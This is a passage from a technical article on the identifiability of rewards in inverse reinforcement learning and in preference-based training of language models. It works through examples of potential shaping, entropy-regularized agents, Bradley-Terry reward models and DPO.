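Surprisingly, $v$ can be any function of the state. For any choice of $v$, adding the discounted future value to the reward from the formula gives $Q(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Substituting this into the expression for $V$ gives $v(s)$ again, because the action probabilities add up to 1. So $v$ is the value function for that reward, and $\pi$ is the best policy.

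Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, there are $nk$ rewards. The policy gives $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, because the last one follows from the others, so it determines $n(k-1)$ combinations of rewards and leaves $n$ numbers free, one for each state. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards, and the policy determines 300 combinations of them and leaves 100 numbers free. One of the free numbers is harmless, because raising $v$ by the same amount in every state only adds a constant to every reward.

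### Two explanations of the same exercise habit

For the person who exercises on 80 percent of days, with $\lambda=1$ and $v$ zero in both states, the reward is the logarithm of the action's probability. If $v$ is instead 10 when fit and 0 when unfit, the reward for resting on a fit day is $\log 0.2+10-0.9\times0=8.39$. The other entries are calculated the same way.

| State today | Action | Reward with $v=(0,0)$ | Reward with $v=(10,0)$ |
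|---|---|---|---|
| Fit | Exercise | −0.22 | 0.78 |
| Fit | Rest | −1.61 | 8.39 |
| Unfit | Exercise | −0.22 | −9.22 |
| Unfit | Rest | −1.61 | −1.61 |

With $v=(0,0)$, the person enjoys exercise more than rest by 1.39 and doesn't care about being fit. With $v=(10,0)$, they dislike exercise, which is 7.61 less rewarding than rest, but being fit is worth 10 a day, so they put up with exercise to be fit tomorrow.

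Both rewards produce the same policy. On a fit day under the $v=(10,0)$ reward, exercising earns 0.78 now and leads to a state worth 10 tomorrow, or 9 after discounting, for a total of 9.78. Resting earns 8.39 now and leads to a state worth 0. The difference is 1.39, and $e^{1.39}$ is 4, so the person is four times as likely to exercise as to rest. On unfit days the totals are $-0.22$ and $-1.61$, which again differ by 1.39.

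If $b$ is the daily benefit of being fit and $c$ is the cost of a session relative to resting, every reward that fits this person satisfies

$$0.9\,b-c=1.39,$$

apart from a constant added to everything. The frequency of exercise reveals the net advantage of exercising, and any split between present cost and future benefit that yields this advantage will fit.

An observer therefore cannot tell whether the person thinks ahead. With the reward $\lambda\log\pi$ and $v=0$, every state has the same value, so planning is irrelevant. Rawat and Rust call this reward a "trivial estimator" that fits any observed behavior perfectly. It is the counterpart of Kreindler and Jameson's cost that explains any control law. Every policy that gives each action some probability is optimal for some reward, so a perfect fit is again no evidence that anyone is pursuing a goal.

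Restricting the reward can make the model testable. If the reward depends only on the state, then $c$ is zero and $b$ must be 1.54. The model then also predicts the same odds of exercising on fit and unfit days, because where each action leads doesn't depend on the current state. A person who exercised on 80 percent of fit days and 60 percent of unfit days would refute this restricted model.

### Maximum entropy as a model of choice

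Maximum-entropy IRL derives the same agent in a different way. In Ziebart and colleagues' 2010 method, the policy has to match discounted totals of *features*, such as whether the person is fit and whether they exercise. Finding the most random policy that matches these totals gives each feature a weight. An entropy-regularized agent would follow this same policy if its reward were the weighted sum of the features.

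The procedure is therefore a choice model, whether or not one accepts the principle that led to it. Rawat and Rust show this through the likelihood, the probability that the model assigns to the observed actions. Raising a feature's weight increases the likelihood when the feature occurs more often in the data than under the model, and decreases it when the feature occurs less often. At the best fit, each feature occurs equally often in both, which is the constraint Ziebart and colleagues started from.

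Different weights can match the same totals. In the exercise example, every pair of weights with $0.9b-c=1.39$ gives the same policy, and therefore the same totals and the same likelihood. A search that climbs the likelihood will stop at a point on this line that depends on where it started.

An earlier version of the method, from 2008, measured the randomness of whole trajectories, including randomness from the environment. Rawat and Rust note that this biases the model toward taking risks when outcomes are uncertain. The 2010 version measures only the randomness in the agent's own choices.

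Cao and colleagues suggest that many maximum-entropy methods tacitly assume a myopic demonstrator, because they make the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its immediate reward. This criticism doesn't seem to apply to the 2010 method. Its algorithm calculates future values every time it updates the weights, so the agent in the model plans ahead. But since $v=0$ always fits, we can't tell from the data whether the real demonstrator planned ahead.

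### Potential shaping and what it leaves out

The free function $v$ was familiar in machine learning before anyone used it to describe the ambiguity of IRL. Designers of reinforcement learning systems often add extra rewards to guide a learner toward a distant goal, and they want to do so without changing what the best policy is. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found which additions are safe. Choose any *potential* $\Phi$, a number for each state, and change the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

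$$r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

These additions cancel along a trajectory, as the product $x_1x_2$ did in the cart's cost, and leave only $-\Phi(s_0)$, which does not depend on the policy. In the exercise example, shaping the $v=(0,0)$ reward with a potential of $-10$ for being fit and 0 for being unfit gives the $v=(10,0)$ reward.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. Unless one knows more about the environment, any change to the reward other than potential shaping or multiplication by a positive number may lead to a worse policy. An observer who infers rewards usually knows more, because the transition probabilities are fixed and the observer can estimate them. More rewards can then count as equivalent.

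For a perfect agent, more rewards explain the same policy because they can vary in how much worse they make the other actions than the best one. For example, making rest less attractive to someone who already exercises every day is not potential shaping, but it doesn't change their behavior. Different rewards can also explain the same policy when outcomes are random. Suppose that exercising leads to a sore knee half the time. A reward of 5 for every session has the same average as a reward of 10 for sessions without soreness and 0 for the others. An agent that maximizes expected reward would act the same way under both, as long as the odds of soreness stay even.

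If the reward is a table of averages over what happens next, as in Theorem 1, the equivalent rewards for an entropy-regularized agent are exactly those that shaping produces. But such a table has the original transition probabilities built in. If an illness left the person unfit every day regardless of exercise, they would still exercise on 80 percent of days under the $v=(0,0)$ table, but on only about one day in 2,000 under the $v=(10,0)$ table.

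### Ranking sources of data by what they hide

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) puts these results into a common framework. It treats a data source as a function that takes a reward and returns the data it would generate with unlimited observation. The source therefore divides all possible rewards into equivalence classes, each containing the rewards that would generate the same data.

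One source is less ambiguous than another if each of its classes lies inside a class of the other. Anything calculated from a source is at least as ambiguous as the source, since a calculation cannot restore a distinction that the data have lost. Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked, because each distinguishes rewards that the other does not. By the same test, ambiguity is harmless for a particular use of the reward if all the rewards within each class give the same result.

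Skalse and colleagues apply the framework to three agents. The first is perfect, and when several actions are tied for best, it takes each of them with some probability. The second is the entropy-regularized agent, which they call the *maximal causal entropy* agent. The third is *Boltzmann-rational*. It also favors better actions exponentially, but it values each action as if it would behave perfectly from the next step on. Ramachandran and Amir used this model in 2007 for a Bayesian form of IRL, which returns a probability distribution over rewards. Rawat and Rust point out that the Boltzmann-rational model treats random choices as mistakes, and that the agent does not account for its own future mistakes.

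The formula for perfect agents, $r=V-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}V-g$, covers all three if $g$ changes its meaning slightly for the entropy-regularized agent. They differ in what an observer learns about $g$:

| Agent | What the policy reveals about $g(s,a)$ |
|---|---|
| Perfectly optimal | Zero for the best actions, an unknown positive number for the rest |
| Boltzmann-rational | $\lambda\log\big(\max_{a'}\pi(a'\mid s)/\pi(a\mid s)\big)$ |
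| Entropy-regularized | $-\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ |

For the two noisy agents, the observer knows $g$ completely and only $V$ is free. Skalse and colleagues prove that both kinds of noisy policy therefore determine the reward up to potential shaping and the redistribution of rewards among chance outcomes, as in the sore knee example. A perfect policy also leaves the sizes of the gaps undetermined, so it is strictly more ambiguous in general.

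So an observer can work out what a perfect agent would do from the behavior of a noisy one, but not the reverse. The Boltzmann-rational agent chooses the optimal action more often than any other. The entropy-regularized agent may not, because it also values states with many good options. But all the rewards that fit its behavior have the same optimal policy, so the observer can find that policy by solving for any one of those rewards.

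The two noisy agents have the same ambiguity, but they are not interchangeable as assumptions. For the person who exercises on 80 percent of fit days and 60 percent of unfit days, each model with $\lambda=1$ yields a set of rewards with two free numbers, but the sets have no reward in common. An observer who assumes the wrong kind of noise will therefore exclude the true reward.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Someone who watches a perfect agent sees only the states it visits. The person who exercises every day is never unfit after the first day, so nobody learns what they would do if they were. The reward for being unfit could therefore take many values, as long as it is too low to make resting worthwhile. The noisy agents try every action, so they eventually visit every state they can reach, and only the rewards of unreachable events stay hidden. *Fast Rates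 for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result for entropy-regularized agents to very general state and action spaces, including continuous ones, when there is a deadline. In that setting, the policy determines the reward except for potential shaping and the rewards of events with zero probability.

### The economists' version of the result

Economists had reached much of this earlier. In 1993 Hotz and Miller showed that, given the distribution of the random shocks, the probabilities of the actions determine the differences between the actions' values. With Gumbel shocks, the log odds between two actions equal the difference in their $Q$ values divided by the scale of the shocks. The policy determines only these differences, because adding the same number to every $Q$ in a state leaves the policy unchanged. In 1994 Rust showed that dynamic choice models are generally not identifiable.

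Rust's proof assumed no random shocks, so it did not cover the models that economists were fitting. In *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, Magnac and Thesmar (2002) studied a two-period model whose shocks could have any continuous distribution. They found that an analyst must fix three things: the discount factor, the distribution of the shocks, and the present and future payoffs of one reference action in every state. Exactly one set of payoffs for the other actions then fits the data. If the analyst fixes these three things differently, another set of payoffs fits just as well.

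Cao and colleagues describe this result as similar to their own. The payoffs of the reference action correspond to the free function $v$, because once the reward of one action is known in each of the $n$ states, the formula in Theorem 1 becomes $n$ linear equations for the $n$ values of $v$. Magnac and Thesmar also credit Manski with showing in 1993 that one cannot infer the discount factor from behavior, because a model in which people ignore the future can reproduce any model in which they plan.

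Rawat and Rust warn that fixing the reward of a reference action is "far from innocuous", since a wrong choice still fits the observed policy perfectly. In the exercise example, it would be natural to set the reward for resting to zero on both fit and unfit days. The formula then gives exercise a reward of 1.39 in both states, so the person appears to exercise for pleasure. But this choice assumes that a day of rest feels no better when one is fit. If the true reward were the $v=(10,0)$ one, the assumption would have removed the benefit of fitness before the analysis began.

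Some comparisons don't depend on the reference payoffs. Magnac and Thesmar show that, with the discount factor and the shock distribution fixed, the data determine the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the agent takes some action now and the reference action next, while in the second it takes the reference action both times. After either plan, it chooses freely. For the exerciser, the first plan is to exercise today and rest tomorrow, and the second is to rest both days. The person is unfit after either plan, so the future from then on is the same. Under either reward in the table, the first plan is worth 1.39 more. We can therefore learn how much more the person values one plan than the other, but not how much of the difference comes from each day.

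### What the randomness contributes

We can learn more about the rewards of a person who sometimes takes the worse action than about those of a person who never does, because how often someone takes the worse action depends on how much worse it is. An entropy-regularized agent would almost never rest if resting were a disaster, but would rest nearly half the time if it made little difference.

An advantage of 1.39 with $\lambda=1$ gives the same behavior as an advantage of 13.9 with $\lambda=10$. Cao and colleagues assume that the observer knows $\lambda$. Without that assumption, behavior doesn't determine the overall scale of the reward, just as it didn't determine the scale of the cost in Kalman's problem.

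The measurement also becomes impractical as the agent gets closer to perfect. If $\lambda$ were 0.1 and the advantage of exercising were still 1.39, the odds would be $4^{10}$ to 1, and the person would rest about once in 2,900 years. The strength of the preference would still be identifiable, but no one could collect enough data to measure it.

The randomness must also depend on the reward. Suppose exercise is always the better choice for someone, but they let a coin decide on two days out of five. They exercise on 80 percent of days, like the person in the example. An observer can learn from their behavior only that exercise is better, not by how much, because the coin's odds are the same whether the advantage is large or small. If the observer assumed they were an entropy-regularized agent, he or she would infer an advantage of 1.39, which the behavior does not support.

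Even when the randomness does depend on the stakes, the inferred rewards vary with its exact distribution. If the shocks follow a normal distribution instead of a Gumbel distribution with the same spread, choosing an action 80 percent of the time implies an advantage about 10 percent larger, while choosing it 99.9 percent of the time implies an advantage about 19 percent smaller. The discrepancy grows for actions that people almost always or almost never take, which also have the fewest observations for checking the assumed distribution.

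## Finding the reward models that explain comparisons of text

A rater who compares two answers chooses noisily, like the person who exercises on most days but not all. An observer can again infer how far apart the two options are in value from how often the rater makes the less common choice. But the rater has no later states to weigh, so the value of an answer is just its reward. Several gaps remain, including some new ones.

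### From choice rates to rewards

Each comparison has a prompt $x$, an answer $y_w$ that the rater preferred and an answer $y_l$ that the rater rejected. If $\sigma$ is the logistic function, the Bradley-Terry model gives this choice the probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$. If the choices are independent, the probability of a whole dataset is the product of these terms. Maximizing that product is the same as minimizing

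$$L(r)=-\sum\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),$$

which is the loss that developers use to train a reward model.

Suppose that many raters compare answers A and B to one prompt, and a share $p$ of them prefer A. If $d$ is the reward of A minus that of B, the average loss is

$$-p\log\sigma(d)-(1-p)\log(1-\sigma(d)).$$

The slope of the loss with respect to the reward difference $d$ is $\sigma(d)-p$, where $p$ is the fraction of people who prefer the first answer. The best fit therefore has $\sigma(d)=p$, or $d=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. If 73 percent prefer A to B, the difference is about 1. If 88 percent prefer B to a third answer C, that difference is about 2. Rewards of 3, 2 and 0 for A, B and C fit these preferences, and so do 103, 102 and 100, because adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the differences unchanged.

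The model also predicts the result of a comparison that nobody has made. A's reward is 3 higher than C's, so about 95 percent of raters should prefer A to C. If the actual share were very different, the model would be wrong. Whatever the share, we couldn't use it to determine the constant.

A second prompt has its own unknown constant. If 73 percent of raters prefer answer D to answer E there, the rewards for D and E are 1 and 0 plus that constant. If both prompts' constants are zero, A scores 3 and D scores 1. If the second constant is 10 instead, D scores 11. Both versions fit every choice, so the comparisons don't determine whether A or D should score higher. For example, the first prompt might ask for a birthday poem and the second for the dose of a drug, and D could be better than E even if both were dangerous doses. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the zero level of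 a reward model as arbitrary for each prompt, even though the network always outputs a definite number.

A convention can remove this freedom. In its simplest analysis, *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) requires the rewards of all answers to a prompt to sum to zero. A, B and C then get 1.33, 0.33 and $-1.67$. These rewards are unique, but zero now means average for the prompt, so if the only two answers both give dangerous doses, the less dangerous one gets a positive reward.

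### The unit of reward

As with the exerciser, choices reveal the strength of a preference only relative to the size of the raters' noise, $\tau$, so the learned reward is measured in units of that noise. The Bradley-Terry loss assumes a noise size of 1, so if raters value answers at $u$, the learned reward is $u/\tau$. A reward difference of 1 between A and B could reflect a mild preference among careful raters or a strong preference among careless ones.

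The unit matters once a developer trains a language model on the reward. For a single prompt, the RLHF objective from the first section can be rewritten as

$$\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_r),\qquad \pi_r(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities in $\pi_r$ add up to 1. The KL term is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the best policy is $\pi_r$. The reward enters this policy only after division by beta.

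The table shows the result for the three answers, assuming no others are possible. In the last column, the reference model assigns probabilities of 0.01, 0.09 and 0.90 to A, B and C.

| Answer | Reward | Beta 1, uniform reference | Rewards doubled | Beta 1, uneven reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.11 |
| B | 2 | 0.26 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| C | 0 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 0.51 |

Doubling a cost in Kalman's problem didn't change the control law, but doubling the rewards here makes the trained model favor high-reward answers more strongly, because the KL penalty does not double with them. Halving beta has the same effect. A developer can therefore correct for any unit of reward by adjusting beta, but the comparisons don't determine which beta is right. The reference model also matters, as the last column shows: C is still the most likely answer even though it has the lowest reward.

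With a beta of 1 and a uniform reference, the trained model produces A and B in the ratio 73 to 27, which is how the raters split. Smaller betas exaggerate the majority's preference. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) tried betas from 0.05 to 5 in one experiment. At 0.1, the odds of A over B would be $e^{10}$, or about 22,000 to 1. That might be reasonable if the 27 percent who chose B did so by mistake, but much less so if they really liked it better.

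### How direct preference optimization picks a reward

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, starts by solving the formula for the best policy for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_r(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ for a real language model, since it is a sum over every possible answer. But it depends only on the prompt, so the last term is a prompt constant and cancels when we compare two answers. Putting the rest into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

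$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)=-\sum\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

The only unknown left is the language model $\pi$, and a developer can adjust it directly.

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues justify this step by defining two rewards as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent rewards predict the same choices (Lemma 1), which is the ambiguity above. They also lead to the same trained model (Lemma 2), because adding a constant for each prompt multiplies every term in $Z(x)$ by the same factor, so training can use any reward in the equivalence class.

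Their Theorem 1 shows that DPO can represent every class, under mild assumptions. Take any reward and subtract $\beta\log Z(x)$. The result is still in the same class, and by the formula above it equals $\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, which is the form that DPO uses. The member that DPO picks is the one for which

$$\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}=1.$$

With a beta of 1 and a uniform reference, A, B and C get 0.75, $-0.25$ and $-2.25$. With a beta of 0.5, they get 0.48, $-0.52$ and $-2.52$. With the uneven reference and a beta of 1, they get 2.43, 1.43 and $-0.57$. The differences between the answers are the same each time, and only the zero point moves. An answer scores zero when training leaves its probability unchanged. B scores below zero in the first case because its probability falls from 0.33 to 0.26, and above zero in the last because it rises from 0.09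 to 0.38. The raters made the same choices in both cases, so we can't tell from the sign of a DPO reward whether people found the answer acceptable.

The constant can still affect how well training goes. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF, estimates from samples how to change the model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues point out that these estimates can vary widely if nothing plays the role of $Z(x)$, which can make training unstable. They also compared DPO with PPO on film reviews, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. DPO achieved more reward than PPO at any given distance from the reference model, even when PPO had access to the true reward. In that case the gap must come from the optimization, since the reward PPO used was not ambiguous.

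### The one-step case of inverse reinforcement learning

DPO's formula is a special case of the one that Cao and colleagues proved for entropy-regularized agents. Their reward is $\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)$ plus a free function $v(s)$, minus the discounted average of $v$ over the next states. With a discount factor of zero, the last part disappears. Writing prompts for states, answers for actions and beta for $\lambda$ leaves

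$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\pi(y\mid x)+v(x).$$

DPO's version has an additional term, $-\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$, which comes from the KL penalty. That penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a reward of $\beta\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for each answer. If an entropy-regularized agent receives this reward and the raters' reward, the total is $\beta\log\pi+v$, so the raters' part is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+v$. The free function $v(x)$ is the prompt constant, which equals $\beta\log Z(x)$ for a given reward.

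If the reference model is uniform, its logarithm is the same for every answer and becomes part of the prompt constant. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, derived this version without a reference model and used it to explain SimPO, a variant of DPO. They then trained models to summarize Reddit posts, using reinforcement learning with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. With a model of 2.8 billion parameters, no setting improved on the starting model, whereas training with the KL penalty remained stable. Smaller and larger models did better at low learning rates, but the entropy bonus did not cause their stability.

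IRL and DPO use the formula in opposite directions. In IRL, an observer sees the policy and solves for the reward. In DPO, the raters' choices supply the differences in reward, and the formula converts them into a new policy. The $\lambda$ in IRL describes the demonstrator and may be unknown, whereas a DPO developer chooses beta, and the unknown noise is in the raters' choices.

### What whole answers and known dynamics remove

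Comparing whole answers doesn't reduce the number of free constants. With four answers each, 1,000 prompts have 4,000 rewards, and comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine 3,000 differences. That leaves 1,000 free constants, the same number as for a noisy policy with 1,000 states and four actions.

These numbers are much less harmful than the free function in the exercise example, which could turn someone who enjoys exercise into someone who dislikes it. A prompt constant adds the same amount to the reward of every answer to that prompt, so it cannot reverse a preference between two of them.

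Within a single answer, the known dynamics of text remove other ambiguities. Nobody has to infer the dynamics from behavior, as Yu and Ni did for a moving system. Each token also has only one possible result, so there are no chance outcomes to shift rewards between, unlike with the sessions that sometimes caused a sore knee. Chance outcomes and their ambiguity return in a conversation, where the user's next message is uncertain, and when a model browses the web without knowing what a page will contain.

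One of the ambiguities from control theory remains, hidden by an assumption. An observer of Yokoyama's rocket could not tell how its designers weighed vertical errors against sideways ones if the two directions did not interact. Prompts don't interact either, but the Bradley-Terry model puts them all on one scale by assuming that raters are equally noisy on every prompt. If raters are twice as noisy on medical questions as on poems, the learned differences between medical answers will be half as large as they should be relative to those between poems.

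### Dividing the credit among tokens

Knowing which tokens made an answer good can be useful. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) treats each token as an action with its own reward. An answer's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards, and the paper models raters as comparing these sums.

Suppose raters' choices imply that the total reward for the answer "Cyril Ramaphosa" is 3 higher than for "Cyril Zuma", and that each word is one token. The first two columns of rewards below have the same totals, so no comparison of complete answers can distinguish them.

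| Token | All credit to the surname | Credit in advance | DPO's division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyril | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Ramaphosa | 3 | 0 | 0.64 |
| Zuma | 0 | −3 | −2.36 |

Applying potential shaping without a discount to the first column gives the second, with a potential of 3 for the text that ends in "Cyril" and zero for the prompt and the finished answers. The third column shows the rewards from DPO with a beta of 1, if the reference model always starts with "Cyril" and then picks each surname half the time. Its totals are lower by 2.36, a constant that depends only on the prompt.

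Potential shaping accounts for all of this ambiguity. If the totals of two sets of token rewards differ only by a constant that depends on the prompt, we can add up the differences between them from the start of the answer to any point in the middle. The state is the whole text so far, so this running sum depends only on the current state. It can serve as a potential once we subtract the constant so that it ends at zero. The ambiguity therefore consists of one free number for every unfinished answer, which is the value of the potential there.

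DPO's reward for each token is $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that this is the original reward plus the change in the value of the text, so it measures how good a token is relative to the value expected before it was chosen. They also prove that any language model is optimal for some token reward, so finding such a reward, like finding Kreindler and Jameson's cost, is not evidence of a goal.

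To see how DPO assigns credit to individual tokens, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two errors. They changed the salary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The trained model's rewards changed on the false details and stayed about the same for the other tokens. The result is encouraging, but it is a single example, and raters had judged only whole summaries. The token rewards show where training changed the model's probabilities, which may not be where a rater would have found fault.

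The credit each token receives also shifts during training. *Se-DPO* (2026) reports that the fifth of tokens with the largest DPO rewards at earlier stages overlapped only partly with the top fifth at the end. In a separate run that learned token weights, the early and final top fifths overlapped by 33.6 percent, compared with 20 percent expected by chance. A model that is still learning should change somewhat, but someone who read the credit as the raters' reasons would find different reasons depending on when training stopped. Labels on whole answers cannot show which assignment of credit is right because they contain no preferences between unfinished answers. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) attributes the sparse signal in token-level training to this limitation.

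### Answers that nobody compared

In the example, raters never compared A with C, but comparisons with B linked them. Suppose instead that raters compare only A with B and C with D, where all four are answers to the same prompt. Raising the rewards of both C and D by 10 changes none of the predicted choices. The rewards in each linked group can be shifted by a separate constant, so the comparisons may not determine the order of two answers, even when they answer the same prompt.

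Real datasets leave most pairs of answers uncompared, since a prompt has an enormous number of possible answers and raters often see only two. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that when the Bradley-Terry model is correct, training recovers the true choice probabilities only for pairs that the data compare. The reward model has to generalize to all other pairs.

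A linear reward model computes $r(x,y)=\eta^\top\phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists features of the prompt and answer and $\eta$ holds their weights. Liu and colleagues note that comparisons identify only the directions of $\eta$ that affect differences in reward. The language model LLaMA 7B provides 4,096 features, so determining every weight would require pairs that differ in 4,096 independent ways. If both answers are always in English, for example, no number of pairs will reveal what raters think of a reply in French. But a few well-chosen pairs can help estimate the rewards of millions of answers that share the same features.

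Pukdee and colleagues measure how well a dataset covers the answers of interest. They take two candidate reward functions and divide their average squared disagreement on the compared pairs by the variance of their disagreement on the answers of interest. The smallest ratio for any two candidates is the *connectivity*. When it is close to zero, at least two candidates nearly agree on the compared pairs but disagree on the answers of interest. If each answer's reward can vary independently, connectivity is zero exactly when the compared pairs do not link all the answers.

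To test the measure, they trained a linear reward model on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, then tested all four models on held-out pairs from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback. Another reward model supplied the correct labels.

| Training data | Average reward margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
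| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

The two datasets that focus on safety had the lowest connectivity and the lowest accuracy on these general-purpose questions. SHP did better than both despite its smaller margins. But the comparison covers only four datasets, and the one with the lowest connectivity did slightly better than the one with the second lowest. The dataset with the highest accuracy also came from the same source as the test data.

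DPO is more exposed to missing comparisons than RLHF with a separate reward model. The DPO loss depends only on the ratios between the probabilities of the compared answers A, B and C. If a model gives them 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, a developer could divide all three by ten and give the remaining 90 percent to a fourth answer D, which nobody compared, without changing the loss. In RLHF, the reward model might also score D too highly, but the KL penalty applies to whatever the model writes, including D. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that without broad coverage, DPO has no performance guarantee and may produce answers unlike any in the data, while the KL penalty prevents RLHF from producing answers that the reference model would never give.

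This helps explain why the probability of the preferred answers often falls during DPO training, along with that of the rejected ones. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues show that some decline is unavoidable. The average DPO reward of answers drawn from the reference model is minus beta times a KL divergence, so it starts at zero and becomes negative as soon as the model changes. For A, B and C with a uniform reference, the average is $-0.58$. Developers often train the reference model on the preferred answers, in which case the average reward of those answers must fall. The decline alone is therefore not a sign of failure. The concern is that the lost probability goes to other answers, which the raters may never have seen.

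Some of those answers may be better than anything in the data. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) warns that if the comparisons include none of the best answers, the reward may not be identifiable among them. The loss then has no term that would make those answers more likely.

### When labels give only the order

The rewards of 3, 2 and 0 are finite because the raters disagreed. If every rater preferred A to B and B to C, the formula $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ would give infinite differences, and the loss would keep falling as the rewards moved apart. *The Importance of Online Data* likewise concludes that a preference can be certain in this model only if rewards are unbounded. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) describes a similar failure that is common in real training, in which the fitted probabilities converge to 1 and the gap between the scores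 grows too large.

When people nearly always choose one answer over another, the share who choose it gives a poor estimate of the difference in reward between the two. Mistaking a share of 73 percent for 72 changes the estimated difference by 0.05, while mistaking 99 percent for 98 changes it by 0.7. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) therefore recommends comparing answers that are fairly close in reward.

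Most pairs in a training set have only one label, which isn't enough to estimate how often one text is chosen over the other. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) stress in *ResponseRank* that a single choice shows only the direction of a preference. Someone who picks apples over oranges and bananas over grapes has not revealed which preference is stronger. This is consistent with the calculation above, which measures strength by the frequency of choices. When each pair has one label, the frequency has to come from similar pairs, and the reward model in effect determines which pairs count as similar.

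Skalse and colleagues worked out what unlimited comparison data would determine about a reward function. They consider comparisons of *trajectories*, which are complete sequences of states and actions from a possible starting state, and of *fragments*, which can start and stop anywhere. They model noisy comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula and assume the noise level is known.

| Theorem | Data | What stays undetermined |
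|---|---|---|
| 3.8 | Noisy comparisons of fragments | Only rewards of impossible events |
| 3.9 | Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Potential shaping with equal potentials at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable events |
| 3.10 | Noiseless order of fragments | At least the scale and rewards of impossible events; in some environments, everything but the order of single-step rewards and which are zero |
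| 3.11 | Noiseless order of whole trajectories | At least the scale and everything in 3.9 |
| 3.12 | Preferences between gambles over whole trajectories | Exactly the scale and everything in 3.9 |

Theorem 3.8 leaves so little ambiguity in the reward because fragments can be very short. Comparing a single step with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero, determines the reward of that step and not just a difference between rewards. Raters of chatbot answers make no such comparisons, so Theorem 3.9 is closer to their situation. It still understates the ambiguity, because it assumes raters can compare trajectories with different starting states, which leaves only one constant undetermined across all of them. When raters only compare answers to the same prompt, a separate constant is undetermined for each prompt.

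In both settings, noisy comparisons leave less ambiguity about the reward than noiseless ones. Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds would not reveal how strong the preferences are.

They also show that the order alone may not be enough to find the best policy when outcomes are uncertain, because the choice can depend on whether a likely gain is worth a small risk of disaster. Text has no such uncertainty within a single answer, so the order would be enough to pick the best one. RLHF also needs the sizes of the rewards, because it weighs gains in reward against a KL penalty. For example, rewards of 100, 1 and 0 rank answers A, B and C the same way as rewards of 0.02, 0.01 and 0. With a beta of 1 and a uniform reference, the first set produces a model that practically always answers A, and the second a model that chooses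 almost at random.

The gambles in Theorem 3.12 can show how strongly a rater prefers one text to another, even if the rater's choices contain no noise. If A, B and C have rewards of 3, 2 and 0, a rater should be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability two thirds and C otherwise. Finding that probability would show that B's reward lies two thirds of the way from C's to A's. But rewards of 6, 4 and 0 would give the same probability, so a developer would still have to choose beta without knowing the unit of reward.

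## Checking whether the remaining ambiguity matters for the use

Someone who has found every reward that fits the data doesn't have to choose between them if they all lead to the same result. Skalse and colleagues state this as a condition on two functions. Let $f(r)$ be the data that a reward $r$ would generate, and let $g(r)$ be whatever someone wants to compute from the reward, such as an optimal policy. The ambiguity is harmless if, for every pair of rewards,

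$$f(r)=f(r')\;\Rightarrow\;g(r)=g(r').$$

The same data can pass this test for one use and fail it for another. Watching someone exercise every day doesn't show how much effort a session takes them. We can forecast whether they will exercise tomorrow without knowing this, but it matters a great deal if we want to forecast whether they would continue if the gym moved an hour away.

### The case for leaving the reward undetermined

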